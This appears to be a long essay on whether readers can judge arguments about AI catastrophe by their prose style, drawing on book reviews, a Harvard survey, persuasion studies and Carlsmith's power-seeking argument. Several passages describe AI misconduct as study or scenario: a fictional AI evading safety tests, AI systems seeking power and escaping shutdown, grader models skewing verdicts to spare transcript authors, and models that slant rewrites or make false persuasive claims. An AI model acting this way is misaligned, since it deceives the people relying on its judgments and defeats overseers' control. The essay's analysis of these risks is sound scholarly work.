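Transformer's *Book Review*, published by an outlet that covers AI policy, is the clearest example of a review that accepted much of the argument but disliked the writing. The reviewer found the core arguments fairly intuitive and agreed that companies must at some point stop building more powerful AI. But they called the style a "bigger issue" than the content, complained of tortuous sentences and a smug tone, and thought the fantasy-novel flourishes made the authors seem less competent. The reviewer conceded that style is a matter of taste.

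Kraus had the opposite reaction, praising the "persuasive prose" but finding the thesis unproven. A reviewer on an effective altruism forum, who had once worked with the authors, also liked the writing throughout and would recommend the book to lay readers, but was not persuaded that superintelligence would kill everyone. In *New Scientist*, Jacob Aron found the book extremely readable but its argument fatally flawed.

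Other reviewers' opinions of the writing matched their opinions of the argument more closely. David Shariatmadari in the *Guardian* praised the book's clarity and took its warning seriously. Adam Becker in *The Atlantic* called the book rambling and condescending, and thought it was wrong. Ball compared the parables to "a school play about road safety" and thought the book skipped an essential step.

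In *More Was Possible*, a review in *Asterisk*, Collier found the book more accessible and slightly less condescending than the authors' earlier writing, but much less coherent. Collier advised newcomers to read Yudkowsky's old blog posts instead because, although they are long and their style can be off-putting, they contain the real argument. In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the reviewer agreed with about half of what the authors said and credited Soares with helping to make Yudkowsky's style readable. The reviewer still found the book maddening because they had to "reconstruct half its argument".

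| Verdict on the prose | Largely accepted the argument | Accepted parts of it or found it unproven | Rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | *Guardian* | Kraus; effective altruism forum reviewer | *New Scientist* |
| Mixed | | Collier; The Argument | |
| Unfavourable | Transformer | Ball | *The Atlantic* |

Some reviews don't fit into the table. Byron, in the *Washington Post*, disliked the repetition, the bold type and the parables, which sometimes read "like gibberish". Byron also thought the book's instructions were vague and that it ignored other reasons to oppose AI, such as job losses and racism, but neither objection settles whether superintelligence would kill everyone. Collier reports that the bloggers Scott Alexander (Astral Codex Ten) and Zvi Mowshowitz both recommended the book to general readers, although they were much less certain of its main premise than its authors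 were.

### Do the two verdicts go together?

Whether these nine reviewers liked the book's prose had little to do with whether they accepted its argument. Those who liked the prose ranged from accepting the argument to rejecting it, and so did those who disliked the prose. But these are only nine of the many published reviews, and some of them stand out because their verdicts on the prose and the argument conflict. A fuller sample might show that people who like the prose are more likely to accept the argument.

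Even then, it would be unclear whether the verdict on the prose influenced the verdict on the argument or the other way around. Pleasant prose might make an argument seem sounder, as some research on processing fluency would suggest. Readers who accept that they are in danger might also forgive a clumsy sentence that those who think the danger is imaginary might find pompous.

Familiarity with Yudkowsky could affect how readers judge both the book's prose and its argument. The forum reviewer was a great fan of Yudkowsky's fiction and thought this might explain why they enjoyed the book. A reader who commented on Transformer's review also found the book quite readable, but suspected that years of reading Yudkowsky had prepared them for it. These readers may also have known the argument well and formed an opinion of it before reading the book.

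Reviewers are unusual readers too. They write for a living, so they may care more about awkward sentences than other people do. Several had also debated AI risk for years.

The endorsements on the book's website are even less representative, because the authors and publisher chose which ones to display. In his announcement, *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, Soares also asked readers with famous friends to help find more. But an endorsement doesn't always mean agreement. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who endorsed the book, was sceptical that the current path of AI development would lead to extinction but thought the authors' proposals deserved serious consideration.

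### Which complaints would a rewrite fix?

An editor could remove much of the book's condescension without changing its premises. Ball noticed that in several parables sceptics scoff at a wiser, more worried character and then die horribly, which a sceptical reader could easily take as an insult. The editor could give the sceptics better lines, shorten the five pages on nuclear reactors and Chernobyl that Transformer's reviewer found misplaced, and explain the technical terms that the same reviewer thought the book rushed past.

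Several reviewers who disagreed about the prose found much the same gap in the argument about how AI gets from its present state to superintelligence, and better writing would not fill it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity will have only one chance to get a superintelligence's goals right. Collier points out that this is much more plausible if AI improves in a sudden leap, because what researchers learn from weaker systems may not apply to the new one. If AI improves gradually, they can learn from failures that don't kill everyone. Collier found only two sentences in the introduction about a sudden leap, and no real defence of the idea.

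Kraus likewise couldn't see why the authors expect a clean break between systems weak enough to study safely and those so strong that there is no turning back. The forum reviewer noted that superintelligence might arrive decades from now, after researchers have had long experience with powerful AI, and that the authors say almost nothing about why that experience wouldn't help. The Argument's reviewer thought the weakest part of the case was the idea that a company might stumble into superintelligence overnight.

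Some of these reviewers had already taken part in this old dispute, so their conclusions are not independent. But Kraus and the forum reviewer liked the prose, so dislike of the writing can't explain their objection. Yudkowsky told Collier that the argument doesn't depend on a sudden leap. If he is right, the book still needs to give more reasons why it doesn't.

Some of the missing reasons are in the book's online supplement. MIRI describes the supplement as containing background and details that "weren't essential to the book", but some reviewers evidently thought they were. Transformer's reviewer, for example, complained that the authors have no compelling explanation of why humans keep monkeys around if superior minds tend to wipe out inferior ones. A reader replied in the comments that the supplement answers a similar question about horses, and that human activity endangers more than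 half of primate species. Including that reply would strengthen the book's argument but leave the authors' overall case unchanged. A reviewer judging the book and a critic judging the authors' position can therefore fairly reach different verdicts.

Other complaints call for evidence, not rewording. The main objection in Changing Lanes' *Book Review* is that the book never establishes that a capable AI system must come to want things. When reposting the review, the reviewer added a recent result from the AI company Anthropic. Models grading transcripts gave positive judgements about 74 per cent of the time when they had learned that a negative judgement would lead to "punishment" for the transcript's author, and 3 per cent of the time when a positive judgement would. The reviewer thought this might be a sign that models are starting to want things. The models may only have learned to avoid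 answers that lead to harm, but the result is still relevant to the objection.

The Sable story would need changes to its plot as well as its prose. Kraus found it unrealistic that the developers of such a capable system would do no real safety testing, and that nobody would suspect AI of starting the pandemic. A revision could add the tests and the suspicion, but it would then have to explain how Sable got past them.

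The parables are harder to classify because they set the book's tone and also give reasons for its claims. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who acknowledge that critics accuse their own work of threatening the world, object that the book offers vague theory, illustrated with long parables and analogies, instead of evidence. Cutting the parable about the Aztecs would make the book sound less like a sermon, but it would also remove a reason to think that a superintelligence could use weapons nobody has foreseen, which is that less advanced societies have often faced such weapons. Transformer's reviewer admired how the book makes this point, while Ball was unimpressed by the parable.

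The authors' full thesis includes the condition that the developers use something like current techniques, which the title omits. Restoring it would make the title longer and clearer without changing their claim. In *Book Review*, Mowshowitz restores the condition but also adds "probably" before "dies", which does change the claim. The forum reviewer was fairly sympathetic to the thesis with its condition but objected that the authors often drop it. To drop it, they need the further premise that nothing people learn or change before superintelligence arrives will make enough difference. A post called *The title is reasonable* defends the wording, arguing that the title is probably true and that the authors' confidence is reasonable given what they believe.

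### The survey at Harvard

The reviewers don't say whether the book changed their estimates of the risk. A survey at Harvard in March 2026 measured such changes, but after a talk based on the book. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and Soares, who gave the talk, reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections, for example that language models might understand human values better than other kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match before-and-after survey answers for 89 of them.

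The median estimate of the risk rose from 50 to 70 per cent, which makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and the reported medians are the midpoints of two of them, 40 to 60 per cent and 60 to 80 per cent. The average rose by much less, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate and six lowered it.

People who knew less about the subject changed their estimates more:

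| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The remaining person had heard nothing about the arguments before. The fall among experts came from only two people, so it could easily be due to chance.

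This pattern fits two different explanations. Newcomers may have changed their minds because the reasons were new to them, while the experts had already taken those reasons into account. Or newcomers may have been less able to judge the reasons and so relied more on the speaker's manner. The researchers also asked about familiarity only after the event, and people who had just heard a surprising argument might have rated their earlier knowledge lower.

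Newcomers' confidence rose too, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole group. Kestin and Soares found that people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, which they interpret as a sign that people were updating their beliefs. But a persuasive speaker could make people more confident even with a bad argument.

The survey can't isolate the effect of style because everyone heard Soares make the same case in the same way, along with the same objections. No comparable group heard a calmer talk or no talk at all, so the researchers also can't rule out that some people gave higher answers because they felt expected to. And because people listened to Soares instead of reading the book, his voice, the exchange with Kestin and the audience's reactions could all have affected their answers.

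Only six people lowered their estimates, so blunt talk of extinction evidently didn't make many in the audience more sceptical. But the audience had chosen to come, and anyone put off by the book's alarming title probably stayed away.

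## Is it ever reasonable to judge an argument by its style?

When readers can't check an argument, its style can be reasonable but usually weak evidence of its quality. Style is much less useful once they have examined the premises, and language models are weakening it further as evidence. It also applies only to the argument, not the conclusion. A muddled argument for or against the likelihood of AI catastrophe doesn't show that its conclusion is wrong, because a better argument may support the same conclusion.

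### Why a reader might use style

Clear prose is some evidence that a writer has thought an argument through, because setting out every premise requires working out what the premises are. Someone can write that AI will seek power "because of instrumental convergence" without asking whether the system's goals might hold it back. A writer who spells out the steps is more likely to notice that question.

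Vocabulary can be a sign of training, and misusing a term is more revealing than using it correctly. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 per cent of trained writers and 40 per cent of untrained ones misuse "orthogonality thesis", for example by treating it as a claim that most intelligent systems will have bad goals. Untrained writers would then be eight times as likely as trained ones to make the mistake, while trained writers would be only about 1.6 times as likely to get the term right (95 per cent against 60). Readers who don't know the term can't spot the mistake.

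Readers also need some way to decide whom to believe without checking everything. Sperber, Clément and colleagues argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation, some of which assess the source of a claim and others its content. Ideally, people would adjust their trust to the topic and the circumstances. For example, a dealer may be reliable about Japanese prints in general but less so when selling one. Such care takes effort, so people often rely on a general impression of the speaker instead.

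People form those impressions very quickly. In one experiment that Sperber and colleagues describe, people rated the trustworthiness of faces they had seen for a tenth of a second, and their ratings correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit. That correlation does not show that either set of ratings was accurate. People can make themselves seem trustworthy, and even trained observers find it hard to detect lies from a speaker's behaviour. Writers have more control than speakers over the impression they make, since they can revise their prose before anyone sees it.

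### What a novice can learn from how experts argue

Many readers of the debate about AI catastrophe have to choose between experts whose reasoning they can't fully assess. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) distinguishes two ways an expert's argument can justify a novice's belief. It can do so directly, when the novice has good reason to accept the premises and sees that they support the conclusion. It can also do so indirectly, when the novice infers from how the expert argues that this expert knows more than their opponent.

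Suppose one expert has a rebuttal for every piece of evidence the other offers, while the other never answers back. A novice can't tell whether the rebuttals are correct, but Goldman thinks having them is some sign of superior knowledge. Quick, smooth replies are a much weaker sign, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. Goldman also cites Scott Brewer's warning that a speaker's demeanour is especially unreliable where people pay well for it, as they do in adversarial courts.

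This suggests paying more attention to whether the writer answers the other side than to how polished the sentences are. However, a writer can appear to answer the other side by responding only to weak objections.

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence available to a novice. Today only an astronomer can say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to look up and see. Predictions about what AI systems can do become checkable in the same way. The prediction that AI will cause human extinction can't be confirmed this way, because nobody would be left to check it. Each year without a catastrophe is only weak evidence against it.

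A novice could instead try to settle the question without relying on experts. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024), a critique of Goldman's approach, agrees with him that this is very unpromising, because experts' training gives them a large advantage. Most readers will therefore have to combine what they can check with what they can infer about the writer.

### Why style can mislead

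Good style in one field can look like bad style in another. A philosopher expects long, abstract reasoning that a machine learning researcher may dismiss as speculative. A reader who knows only one field's habits may mistake an unfamiliar style for poor thinking.

Style also depends on a writer's first language. Dalaman, Kalay and Kettlewell (2025), in *Bridging Language Barriers*, classified over a million academic authors as native or non-native English speakers and found that language models had narrowed the gap between the two groups in the variety of words they used. Anyone who had treated a varied vocabulary as a sign of good research was therefore partly rewarding authors for having grown up speaking English.

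An insulting tone gives readers almost no reason to think an article is wrong. The philosopher Paul Grice, whom Sperber and colleagues quote, observed that people who present a logical argument want their audience to accept the conclusion because it follows from the premises, not because the audience trusts them. Calling an article smug or hysterical may be fair criticism of its author, but it doesn't address the premises. A reader with little time can still reasonably stop reading an insulting article.

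### How much is clear prose worth?

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a cue should change a reader's mind. For style, it is:

> the chance of this style if the argument is sound ÷ the chance of this style if the argument is flawed

Suppose that 70 per cent of sound arguments and 50 per cent of flawed ones are clearly written. When an argument is clearly written, the reader multiplies the odds that it is sound by 70 ÷ 50, or 1.4. If the reader first thought it equally likely to be sound or flawed, the odds were 1 to 1 and become 1.4 to 1, a probability of about 58 per cent. If the prose is unclear, the reader multiplies by 30 ÷ 50, or 0.6, and the probability falls to about 38 per cent.

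These figures are also invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones for arguments about AI catastrophe. Experiments on fluency measure how much ease of reading sways people, not how much it should. But the example shows that even a fairly large difference in how often sound and flawed arguments are clear justifies changing one's mind only slightly. A reader who first gives an argument a 10 per cent chance of being sound should raise that to only about 13 per cent.

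### Why the cue counts for less after checking

Suppose that 40 of every 100 flawed arguments contain careless mistakes, and 8 of those 40 are clearly written. The other 60 contain subtle mistakes that a careful writer might make, and 42 of those are clearly written. In total, 50 of the 100 are clearly written, as before.

Now suppose the reader checks the premises and catches every careless mistake but none of the subtle ones. Of the 60 flawed arguments that pass, 42 (70 per cent) are clearly written, the same share as among sound arguments, so the likelihood ratio for clear prose falls to 1. If there were 100 sound arguments at the start, they make up 100 of the 160 that pass, and the reader should be about 63 per cent confident in any of them, whether or not it is well written.

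A reader who also multiplies the odds by 1.4 because the prose is clear will mistakenly end up at 70 per cent. In this example, clear prose was evidence only that the argument contained no careless errors, and the reader has already established that. Someone who has checked only two of five premises can still use style as evidence about the other three.

Goldman makes the same point about experts who agree. If a second expert would follow the first just as readily whether the first was right or wrong, the second expert's agreement adds no evidence, however reliable both are. Features of style can overlap in the same way. One good editor may be responsible for a paper's clear sentences, tidy structure and correct terminology. A reader who counts each of these as a separate ratio of 1.4 will go from 50 to 73 per cent, even though all three together may show little more than that the writer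 had help.

### What language models do to the signal

A language model can now do that editor's work for almost anyone. The table continues the first example, in which 70 per cent of sound arguments and 50 per cent of flawed ones are clear without help. It assumes that the model makes every text it edits clear, and that the reader initially thinks an argument is as likely to be sound as flawed and can't tell who used the model.

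| Who uses the model | Sound arguments that are clear | Flawed arguments that are clear | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a clear argument is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70% | 50% | 1.4 | 58% |
| Half of all writers | 85% | 75% | 1.13 | 53% |
| Everyone | 100% | 100% | 1 | 50% |
| 20% of writers with sound arguments, 80% of those with flawed ones | 76% | 90% | 0.84 | 46% |

Readers can't judge an argument by its polish if a tool polishes every text alike. But if people with weak arguments use the tool more, polish is a slight reason to doubt the argument.

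Something similar may have happened in science. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted before formal publication, and found that the use of language models had reversed the relationship between complex writing and quality. According to the news site Stuff, complex language was associated with a higher chance of publication for papers written without AI and a lower chance for papers written with it.

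Complex writing isn't necessarily clear, and publication is an imperfect measure of quality. Editors may also judge a paper more harshly if they recognise a model's prose. But the finding suggests that the signs readers have learned to associate with careful work can become misleading within a few years. Losing those signs isn't entirely bad, since language models also remove some of the unfair advantage that native speakers had.

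### Do language models persuade through style?

Language models can also write the whole argument. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human, and then rated it again. The humans included 56 elite debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policies and researched them in advance, but the AI systems still changed people's ratings by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

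Confident wording doesn't seem to explain the AI systems' advantage. They used fewer intensifying words than the humans, but also fewer hedges, and accounting for both did not reduce their advantage. The amount they wrote is a better explanation. Their replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters' replies averaged about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

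Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of factual claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. Counting only accurate claims predicted persuasiveness less well, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. The share of a partner's claims that were false was barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the partner had lied or made things up.

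*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of 76,977 people, found that telling models to concentrate on facts and evidence made them 27 per cent more persuasive than just telling them to be persuasive. It also made some of them less accurate. With that instruction, 62 per cent of one GPT-4o version's claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims, because telling another model to make up information increased its errors without making it more persuasive.

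Facts did more than confident wording to persuade people, but Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why the number of claims matters. Each claim may add a little support, or a longer list may be more likely to include one that appeals to a particular person. People may also treat a long list as a sign of a strong case, as readers do when they count reasons instead of weighing them. If so, a large amount of evidence works as a cue much as polish does, even though evidence is part of an argument's substance. A model can produce dozens of claims within minutes for or against the view that AI will cause a catastrophe, so the number of claims is a poor guide to which side is right.

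A model-written article may be less persuasive than these results suggest. In the 2025 study, conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message that people read. In the 2026 study, the effect of talking to an AI system fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. The policies in that study were ordinary political issues, on which people may have firmer opinions than they do on AI catastrophe.

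### Methods that favour the truth

In *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), a post on Slate Star Codex, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that some methods of persuasion favor people who are right. He calls logical debate an "asymmetric weapon" because, under ideal conditions, the side with the truth can present stronger evidence. Rhetoric, moving documentaries and violence are symmetric because they work equally well for either side. For example, a health agency can make a moving film about a smoker with lung cancer, but a tobacco company can make one about someone whose cancer came from asbestos. Alexander argues that people who rely on symmetric methods can win only by coincidence, though he would still use them because the other side will.

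The likelihood ratio applies to a writer's methods of persuasion. If a method persuades equally well whether a claim is true or false, its success is no evidence for the claim.

Alexander admits that the ideal conditions for this kind of debate may never occur. It requires two people who respect each other, want to learn something and can look up simple facts. The experiments with language models show how much the last condition matters. If people can't tell true claims from false ones, a conversation full of evidence may help both sides about equally, even though it looks like logical debate. LessWrong's *Asymmetric Weapons* mentions a warning by Davis Kingsley that some methods may even favour the side that is wrong.

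Clear writing can favour the truth by making errors easier to see, so good writing is not always symmetric in Alexander's sense, even though either side can hire a good writer. Sperber and colleagues explain how this could happen. To understand a statement, people call up related beliefs, and they may then notice if the statement conflicts with them. If you believe that Gil is a doctor and hear that he is 22, you notice the problem because you know how long medical training takes. An idea that people only half understand can escape this check, especially if they trust an authority to know what it means.

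Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments on jargon offer some support for judging an argument by its style, since unfamiliar terms made circular explanations harder to tell from complete ones. However, smooth writing isn't always clear, and it can hide a missing step in the argument.

Clear writing makes flaws easier to find, so it can be useful even when it isn't a sign of a careful author. Suppose that clear and unclear arguments each have a 50 per cent chance of being sound, and that a reader who checks them catches 80 per cent of the flawed ones if they are clear but only 40 per cent if they are unclear. A reader who admires the prose but doesn't check the argument should stay at 50 per cent. If the reader checks and finds no flaw, the chance that the argument is sound rises to about 83 per cent if it is clear and 63 per cent if it is unclear.

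## How can an evaluator separate presentation from substance?

An evaluator working alone can write out an argument's premises in plain language and mark the gaps between them before rating it. A more reliable method is for a panel to rate sound and flawed arguments that several people have written in several styles, and then compare the ratings. Language models can help with both methods, but their rewrites tend to change the meaning, and their ratings favor some styles over others.

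### Taking one argument apart

These steps suit a reader with an hour to spend on one article:

1. List the conclusion and the premises, one claim to a line.
2. Replace each term of art with its definition.
3. Mark any step that the argument needs but leaves out.
4. Restore qualifiers that the author gives elsewhere, such as dates, amounts and probabilities.
5. Write down what evidence would raise or lower confidence in each premise.
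6. Rate the argument.

The table applies the first four steps to the alarmed version of Carlsmith's argument, which began "We have reason to be afraid".

| Alarmed wording | Rebuilt premise | Missing step |
|---|---|---|
| Companies will be able to build AI that plans and far outperforms the best of us | By 2070, companies will be able to build AI that carries out plans, understands what power would let it do, and outperforms the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion | |
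| They will be strongly tempted to use it | They will have strong incentives to build and use such systems | |
| Giving it the right goals will be much harder than making it look ready | Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look good enough to use | Tests won't reveal the difference, or companies will use the systems anyway |
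| Some systems will seek power, which is useful for almost any goal | Some systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage in total | Their goals will give them too little reason to hold back |
| Until we lose control forever | This will grow until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | Attempts to stop the systems will fail |
| (Unstated) | Losing power in this way would destroy humanity's long-term potential | The passage needs this whole premise |

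The alarmed passage has no obvious jargon, but "the right goals" works like a technical term. A newcomer might think it means good morals, while Carlsmith's premise is only about whether a system would seek power that nobody meant it to have.

Restoring the qualifiers reveals a bigger problem that an evaluator would miss by only deleting the frightening words. The passage ends by calling each step likely once the previous one has happened, and so do the two calmer versions. But Carlsmith gives two of the premises, the ones about goals and permanent loss of power, only a 40 per cent chance.

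For the fifth step, the evaluator might write:

| Premise | Would raise confidence | Would lower confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI systems run large research projects without help | Progress in strategy and persuasion stalls for a decade |
| Incentives | Agents that plan replace simpler tools in most industries | Groups of narrow, specialised systems do the same work equally well |
| Goals | Systems that passed every test pursue other aims once in use | Training against power-seeking still works in unfamiliar situations |
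| Seeking power | Companies keep using systems that have caused serious accidents | Small early failures lead to effective safeguards |
| Permanent loss | Governments can't shut down a system that has spread | People repeatedly contain such systems |

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* similarly translates Carlsmith's premises into narrower claims that evidence can address. The unstated sixth premise is harder to translate this way because it depends largely on values. Someone who expects AI systems to create a good future without us could accept the other five premises and reject the sixth.

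### What the rewrite may distort

The rewrite removes the word "afraid", the references to "us" and the rhythm that makes gaps in the argument easy to miss. It may also remove some of what the writer meant. Replacing "tempted" with "strong incentives" loses the suggestion that companies will know they are doing something unwise. "We have reason to be afraid" is partly a claim that fear is a fitting response, which someone could defend or dispute.

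Adding material is risky too. The $1 trillion threshold is Carlsmith's, and another writer making a similar argument may have had a lower one in mind. An evaluator should therefore restore a qualifier only if the author stated it, and label any other addition as a suggestion. Two people can do the exercise separately and compare their lists. If the lists differ, the text is probably ambiguous at those points.

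Listing an argument's missing steps can make it look weaker than a rebuttal that nobody has examined as closely. An evaluator can correct for this by listing the rebuttal's missing steps too.

### Giving each premise a probability

Carlsmith gives each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true: 65 per cent for capability, 80 for incentives, 40 for goals, 65 for seeking power, 40 for permanent loss and 95 for the claim that this would be a catastrophe. Multiplying these gives Carlsmith's overall figure of about 5 per cent.

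This makes it easier for readers to say exactly where they disagree. Someone who accepts every figure except the one for goals, which they would put at 80 per cent, gets a total of about 10 per cent. The total depends heavily on such choices, and ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent when Carlsmith tried low and high estimates for all the premises.

Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, argues that this way of estimating can make almost anything look improbable. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50 per cent chance, for a total of about 2 per cent. Once Trump had passed four of them, Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74 per cent. Yudkowsky blames three habits:

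- When people suppose that an early step has happened, they don't change their view of the later steps enough.
- They overlook other routes to the same outcome.
- They avoid probabilities near 0 or 100 per cent, so every extra step lowers the total.

*Multiple stage fallacy*, another account of the example, is fairer to Silver. It accepts that a low estimate may have been reasonable in advance, and criticises only the 50 per cent chances for the last two stages, arguing that they should have taken Trump's earlier successes into account. One surprising nomination is also poor evidence against breaking a forecast into stages. In a discussion of Yudkowsky's post, a participant in a forecasting tournament recalled that its best forecasters broke questions down like this all the time.

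Soares applies the objection to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. A person who wants to seem reasonably uncertain might give every step about 50 per cent. The total is then about 1.6 per cent with six steps but 12.5 per cent with three. Soares's own estimate also varied with the number of steps. It was 77 per cent with three and 69 per cent with six.

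The number of steps is therefore partly a matter of presentation. The same case for catastrophe can seem several times less likely because a careful writer has split it into more steps, and a sceptic who wants a low final probability has a reason to keep splitting.

Carlsmith had anticipated some of this and included a three-premise version, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which also multiply to about 5 per cent. But Carlsmith was already used to the longer version and tried to keep the two consistent, so the match is only weakly reassuring.

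Soares suggests also listing what survival would require. If humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research community, and the chances of these are 50, 75 and 60 per cent, survival looks only 22.5 per cent likely. Carlsmith replied that people might survive without all three, so this list can also overlook routes to the outcome. Carlsmith also argued that some claims do depend on many conditions, such as a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them.

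Multiplying the probabilities of an argument's steps is correct as long as each probability takes the earlier steps into account, so the bias comes from the numbers people put in. An evaluator can check for this bias by estimating the probability of the conclusion in three ways: directly, through the premises, and through the conditions for survival. If the direct estimate is 30 per cent and multiplying through the premises gives 5 per cent, at least one of them is wrong, and finding out why is more useful than averaging them.

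### Do warnings, rating forms and maps help people?

Rating accuracy, clarity and other qualities separately can help keep good prose from raising every score, but it may not help every evaluator. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models judge answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Separate ratings improved the language models' evaluations, particularly of accuracy, but made no significant difference to the crowd workers', perhaps because people can't mark down a factual error they don't recognize.

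General warnings seem weak for a similar reason. Specific warnings worked better in the experiments on repeated statements, so "beware of jargon" is probably less useful than "this sentence doesn't explain why the system would want power". Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments provide better support for having readers answer a follow-up question or explain the matter themselves.

An argument map is a diagram that connects a conclusion to the reasons for it and the objections to those reasons. Its main advantage over a list is that it shows which reasons depend on each other and which stand alone. Carlsmith's argument fails if any one of its premises is false. If a writer offers several separate routes to catastrophe, refuting one does not refute the others. Prose can easily blur this difference, and a reader who misses it may multiply probabilities that should not be multiplied.

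Jargon such as "instrumental convergence" obscures as much in an argument map as it does in a sentence. Students in critical thinking courses that use maps draw many of them, so better test scores afterwards could come from weeks of practice at analysing arguments. Those scores wouldn't show that a finished map helps someone who sees it once. To test that, researchers could give half of a panel a map along with the text and see whether that half is better at telling strong arguments from weak ones.

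### A design for a panel

A panel can run that test, or compare styles, as follows:

1. Choose arguments for and against the likelihood of AI catastrophe, make a flawed copy of each, and add controls with no bearing on the conclusion, such as AI Impacts' text about music.
2. Have several writers produce versions in every style. If one person writes all the plain versions and another all the technical ones, the result may only show who writes better.
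3. Ask specialists who know the terms to list the premises of each version. If the lists for two styles of the same argument differ, rewrite one of them.
4. Remove the authors' names, and give each reader only one version of any argument. (Swapping names is a good experiment, but a separate one.)
5. Ask how well the reasons support the conclusion, how trustworthy the author seems and how likely the conclusion is, as three separate questions.
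6. Compare discrimination between styles as well as average ratings.

The last step matters most. In this invented example, readers rate arguments on a seven-point scale, and half of the arguments in each style are sound:

| Style | Sound | Flawed | Average | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Jargon | 4.6 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 0.8 |

Jargon raises the average rating by 0.2 but cuts discrimination, the gap between ratings of sound and flawed arguments, from 2.0 to 0.8. A researcher who tested only sound arguments would find that jargon lowers ratings by 0.4, and one who tested only flawed arguments would find that it raises them by 0.8, but neither would notice the loss of discrimination.

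The average also depends on the share of arguments that are sound. If three-quarters were sound, the plain versions would average 4.5 and the jargon versions 4.4, so jargon would seem slightly harmful. Changing the share would not affect discrimination.

Suppose individual ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5. A random rating of a sound argument would then be higher than a random rating of a flawed one about 83 per cent of the time with plain wording and 65 per cent with jargon, compared with 50 per cent if raters were guessing.

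An effect this big is easy to detect. If each person rates one argument, about 50 people for each of the four combinations would give researchers an 80 per cent chance of finding it. Real effects may be much smaller. If jargon reduced discrimination by only 0.3, the study would need nearly 800 people per combination, or about 3,100 in total. It would also need many different arguments, because testing only one sound text and one flawed text can show little about style in general, however many people read them.

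### Who decides which arguments are sound?

The design needs a judgment of each argument's soundness that doesn't depend on its style or on readers' ratings. Polling experts on whether catastrophe is likely can't provide this, because experts disagree, and an argument would count as "sound" if it reached the majority's conclusion. Having readers pick the strong arguments in a pretest is circular, a problem O'Keefe found in older persuasion research.

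Planted logical flaws are the safest option, because people who disagree about AI can still agree that reasoning is bad. For example, a flawed argument for catastrophe could give each of five steps an 80 per cent chance and conclude that catastrophe is 80 per cent likely, instead of about 33 per cent. A flawed argument against catastrophe could add up a hundred separate 1 per cent risks and conclude that an AI system's plan is certain to fail, when the risk is about 63 per cent. To test more than arithmetic, the study could also include circular reasoning or an unannounced switch from "some systems" to "all systems".

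Before the study, a few people who fear AI catastrophe and a few who dismiss it should check every pair. If either group defends a supposed flaw, the researchers should drop that flaw. The jump from "power is useful" to "AI systems will seek power" would probably fail this check, since its defenders think the rest of their case justifies it.

In an experiment of this kind, "sound" means only that the conclusion follows from the premises as strongly as the writer states. Philosophers usually also require the premises to be true, but the experiment can't establish that. The results would therefore show how style affects people's ability to spot bad reasoning, but not their ability to spot a false claim about what AI systems will do.

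Planted flaws may also be too obvious or too subtle. The Nijmegen students hardly mentioned the flaws in the argument for an oral exam, and if nobody notices a flaw, whatever the style, the study can't compare styles. A small pilot with the plain versions would show whether the flaws are too easy or too hard to notice.

### Language models as rewriters

A language model could write dozens of versions of an argument in minutes, but it might change the claims along with the wording. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine models draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics, telling them to preserve the original text's voice and meaning. Every model introduced a consistent slant on at least some topics. One of Google's Gemma models, for example, shifted posts about feminism towards support and posts about atheism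 towards opposition.

The models' answers to direct questions only partly predicted the slant of their edits. Models that gave more favourable answers about something also tended to shift posts further towards it (a correlation of 0.41), but they shifted posts against atheism despite answering favourably about it. Models from different companies had broadly similar slants, so averaging results from several of them may not remove the slant.

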